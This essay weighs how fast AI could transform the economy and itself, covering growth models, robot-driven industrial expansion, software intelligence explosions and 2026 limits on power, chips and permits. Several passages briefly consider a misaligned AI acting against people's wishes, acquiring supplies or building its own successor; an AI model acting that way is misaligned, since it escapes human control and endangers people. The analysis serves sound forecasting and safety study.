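So far production has developed much more as Hanson described. AI companies in 2026 depend on long chains of suppliers for chips, memory and power, and the American ammunition programme showed that a country can need many years to start making even a few chemicals at home. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because a capable AI could buy what it needs while it builds its own supply. But building that supply would take time, and the AI would depend on its suppliers until then.

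### What intelligence can't hurry

Few people dispute that AI speeds up tasks unevenly. Even *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an otherwise very optimistic essay about AI by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists several limits on what extra intelligence can achieve. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and experiments often have to be done in sequence. Some questions lack data, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. People may refuse consent or forbid a project by law. The laws of physics rule some things out altogether.

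Even with these limits, Amodei expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, making it roughly ten times faster. He was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year.

Faster discovery alone would not deliver the medical progress Amodei expects within a decade. Testing and approving a new drug now takes more than 11 years on average, so a drug designed at the start of that decade would still be awaiting approval at the end. Amodei argues that trials take so long partly because most drugs work only slightly, and that a strong effect shows up sooner and in fewer patients. The Covid-19 vaccines support his argument. But slowly progressing diseases and rare side effects would still slow trials of even very good drugs.

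Progress is also uneven within intellectual work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from *broad* ones that raise economic output. AI may advance much faster where a computer can easily check the result, as in software and mathematics. They think this could bring solutions to famous mathematical problems alongside slow progress in messier fields, which fairly describes what has happened in mathematics in 2026. They add that a narrow system might still discover something broadly useful, such as a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

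### How essential are the slow tasks?

Jones and Tonetti forecast growth using a model in which every task is essential and automation helps researchers find new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite in about 2060. Income can't actually become infinite, so the date only marks roughly when the limits in the model stop holding growth back.

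Jones illustrates the effect of weak links with software, which makes up about 2% of American output. If people had unlimited software and nothing else changed, they would be only about 2% richer.

Other economists have made similar or lower near-term forecasts. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points.

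These results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, has a central value of 0.61 and a range that extends to 0.83, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI could do unlimited amounts of half of all tasks and people still did the other half, output could rise to 1.35 times its original level at an elasticity of 0.3, about 3 times at 0.61 and about 30 times at 0.83. Nobody has measured the elasticity for an economy in which AI does most of the work.

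The definition of a task also matters. Jones and Tonetti define tasks broadly, so farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Under this definition, every task is quite plausibly essential. But AI can then remove a bottleneck by finding a new way to do the task, so we can't tell how long a task will stay slow just from knowing that it is essential.

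The weak-link argument can even support a late but very sudden acceleration. Suppose that automating a task makes it 100 times as productive, that the elasticity is 0.5 and that people don't move between tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Output, compared with none automated |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the last tenth of the tasks raises output elevenfold, more than automating the first nine tenths. If automating that last tenth takes 50 years, the economy grows by about 5% a year. If it takes 20 years, growth is about 13% a year, and if it takes 5 years, about 61%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concludes more generally that automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks, so if full automation is possible, growth stays moderate only if automation is spread over a long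 period.

The main disagreement is therefore about dates. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because automation will come earlier than the economists assume. Tom Davidson and three economists developed a model in 2026 that allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks. For that to happen, the automation of tasks has to advance fast enough, according to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026).

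None of these growth models handles legal and regulatory permission well. GATE, for example, does not yet include rules that might stop AI from doing the work of lawyers or judges. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply, so the pump maker in the first example would face no delay from the regulator. Models of this kind therefore probably show AI affecting heavily regulated work too early.

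### How long will they stay slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the slow tasks will stay slow for decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful applications and from adoption. Adoption can only go as fast as people and organisations change their habits, and it is slower in dangerous settings. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good results, but in use it missed two thirds of cases.

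They also cite an August 2024 survey that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Because most of them used it rarely, it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. AI has improved greatly since then, but more recent evidence is similar. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

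Executives may overlook small gains, and a firm that adopted capable agents only this year has had little time to see results. AI also spreads more easily than electric motors did, because an office can use it on the computers it already owns. The T-7A and the Texas shell plant support Narayanan and Kapoor better than these surveys do, since neither project could have solved its problems by installing a program.

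Davidson and the researcher Rose Hadshar describe in detail how the physical bottlenecks might be overcome. They call this process the "industrial explosion" and expect it to start after AI has automated intellectual work and to go more slowly at first.

In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, people still do the physical work but AI directs it. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives them instructions in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could bring most workers close to the level of the best, doubling output. If all firms became as well organised as the best, output would triple from there, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again. They put the combined gain at about tenfold within a few years, without better robots.

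The fastest wartime shipyards were five times as fast as the slowest, partly because of differences in equipment and local workforce that advice can't change. Making ten times as many goods would also take nearly ten times the material, unless products changed. Better instructions for factory workers wouldn't help open mines or settle disputes over building permits.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. They reach their figure in two ways:

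- American manufacturers produce goods worth about half of their physical capital each year. If they made only new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Running day and night under AI control could cut this to a year or less.
- A humanoid robot costs roughly $100,000. If it worked around the clock and twice as well as an average labourer, it would do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots, instead of renting existing ones, brings the estimate back to about a year.

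The first method leaves out the mines, power stations and transport that factories rely on. A robot economy that also had to double these would need more capital for the same output, so it would take longer to double.

Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on experience in other industries, that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. At a middle value of three, the number of robots would grow from a million to a billion in a little over five years, instead of ten at a constant pace. In a third stage, very small machines might double in number within days or weeks. The evidence for this is much weaker, because it is an analogy with fruit flies and rats.

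Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that people may choose not to automate fully, and they mostly set aside resource shortages. Their figures therefore describe how fast industry could grow if people did little to slow it. Even then, several years would pass between the automation of intellectual work and a robot economy large enough to match human labour.

### A slow economy may not be a safe one

Yudkowsky accepts that regulated sectors may lag, but he doesn't find this reassuring. If rules keep AI out of construction and medicine, a very dangerous system could exist while economic growth still looks ordinary. In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he said he expected world output to stay on trend until the world ends.

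In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted a visible warning in which world output would double within four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubled within one year. He expected people to be using weaker AI systems profitably before more powerful ones arrived. The evidence on bottlenecks counts somewhat against this prediction, because if approval and adoption take years, more powerful systems may arrive before the earlier ones have raised output much.

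Jones adds that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Production needs every link in the chain to work, so breaking just one can be enough to cause great damage. Jones gives the example of someone misusing an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Physical bottlenecks give some protection against some dangers, but delays from regulation and sales are a poor reason to expect safety. A criminal, or an AI acting against people's wishes, would ignore regulators and would not need customers. To build new weapons or factories, either would still need materials, equipment and a way to test what they built. An attack on computer systems needs very little of this.

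### Can AI research escape the bottlenecks?

AI research is the most likely exception to the argument for a gradual takeoff. A company needs little outside approval to improve its own models, and before it sells a new model to anyone, it can use that model to help develop the next one. This could lead to a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even if the number of chips and human researchers stays the same.

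*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares giving engineers faster computers with making the engineers themselves think faster. At the time, computing power doubled about every 18 months. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten this only to 17 months or so, because computers weren't what held them back. But if the engineers themselves ran as software on Intel's chips, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling. The next doubling would then take 9 months, the one after that 4½, and in theory the whole series, including the first doubling, would fit into three years. Yudkowsky stressed that this was an illustration, and that progress would stop at any obstacle the faster engineers couldn't think their way past.

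AI researchers would run on chips, but they would also need chips for their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the companies changed their mix of staff and computing as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

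The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing depends on the model. If progress depends on the total amount of computing, the elasticity is 2.58, so researchers can easily replace computing with better ideas. If progress depends on the number of experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate can't be distinguished from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. In that case, a software explosion could occur only if discoveries made later ones easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

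Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle which model is right. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same level every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate from Epoch AI that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the ratio of research to training computing changed much over the decade, both results are unreliable.

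Besides a shortage of computing, a takeoff could be limited by how much research can go on at the same time, which Trammell (2026) examines in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Even an unlimited number of today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try an improvement before they could build on it. Likewise, some calculations in an AI training run must wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work.

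Research has a critical path too. In Trammell's analysis, its effect depends on how quickly the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the limit on dividing up research makes no difference. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. AI researchers have an advantage in dividing up work because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share all their notes. Trammell thinks a technological explosion remains probable, but nobody has measured how fast these tools improve.

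In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli tested recent trends against a model in which a software explosion has two requirements. AI must take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough, and it must also get cheaper to run, so that the same chips can support more AI researchers. Each requirement must score above 1. The first scores 3.45 and the second only 1.07.

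Both scores are very uncertain. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within the range of published estimates, an explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, though he says this is not the probability of one. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from one input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

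The model leaves out Trammell's limit on parallel work and any shortage of computing for experiments and training, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Adding either could only reduce the 49%. But Tadepalli also holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed, and both are growing.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. By their rough calculation, this requires each additional point on an Epoch AI index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, well below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required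 a roughly tenfold gain.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and the company's research also depends on computing. This strengthens the case against a self-sustaining acceleration in that period. But the average covers more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. If the latest points on the index are worth much more than the earlier ones, the company may be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

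Tadepalli's and Cunningham's results are compatible because one is about whether progress would keep accelerating in the long run if recent trends continued, and the other is about how strong the feedback was up to spring 2026. Together they suggest that a software explosion had not begun by then but could not be ruled out.

In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing (the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median among a group of people with good forecasting records was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are of different events, and a shortage of chips could still hold back a system that can build its successor.

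Progress in AI could also speed up chip design. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a feedback loop in which AI does all the research at companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. These companies could then make better chips without building more factories. This loop is slower than the one in software, because somebody still has to manufacture each new design, test it and install it in a data centre.

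### Power, memory and caution in 2026

AI progress has so far depended heavily on more computing power. One common measure of a model's capability is the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. By the estimate Tadepalli uses, better software accounts for 46% of this growth and additional computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and software improved no faster, the doubling time would rise to more than nine months.

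The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At that pace it would grow almost 400-fold in five years. But the International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to only about double by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency says that growth is limited by slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, which joins processors and memory into one working unit. More efficient chips will make up part of the difference, and AI can take a larger share of the electricity, but a 400-fold increase in computing capacity on twice the power looks very unlikely.

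Permission to build data centres has also become a limit. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, according to the report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

AI companies can get around some shortages by outbidding other buyers. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, so phone makers pay more and sell fewer phones. The shipyards and vaccine plants also got materials ahead of other buyers, but through government priority rather than higher bids. Once AI uses most of the supply, taking more from other buyers no longer helps much, and manufacturers have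 to build new plants.

Safety testing can also delay AI. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that in September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

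Such a delay holds back customers more than it holds back AI research. The company can keep using the model internally while it works on the faults, unless its safety rules also restrict internal use. Release rules alone could therefore widen the gap between what AI can do inside a company and what the public has seen it do.
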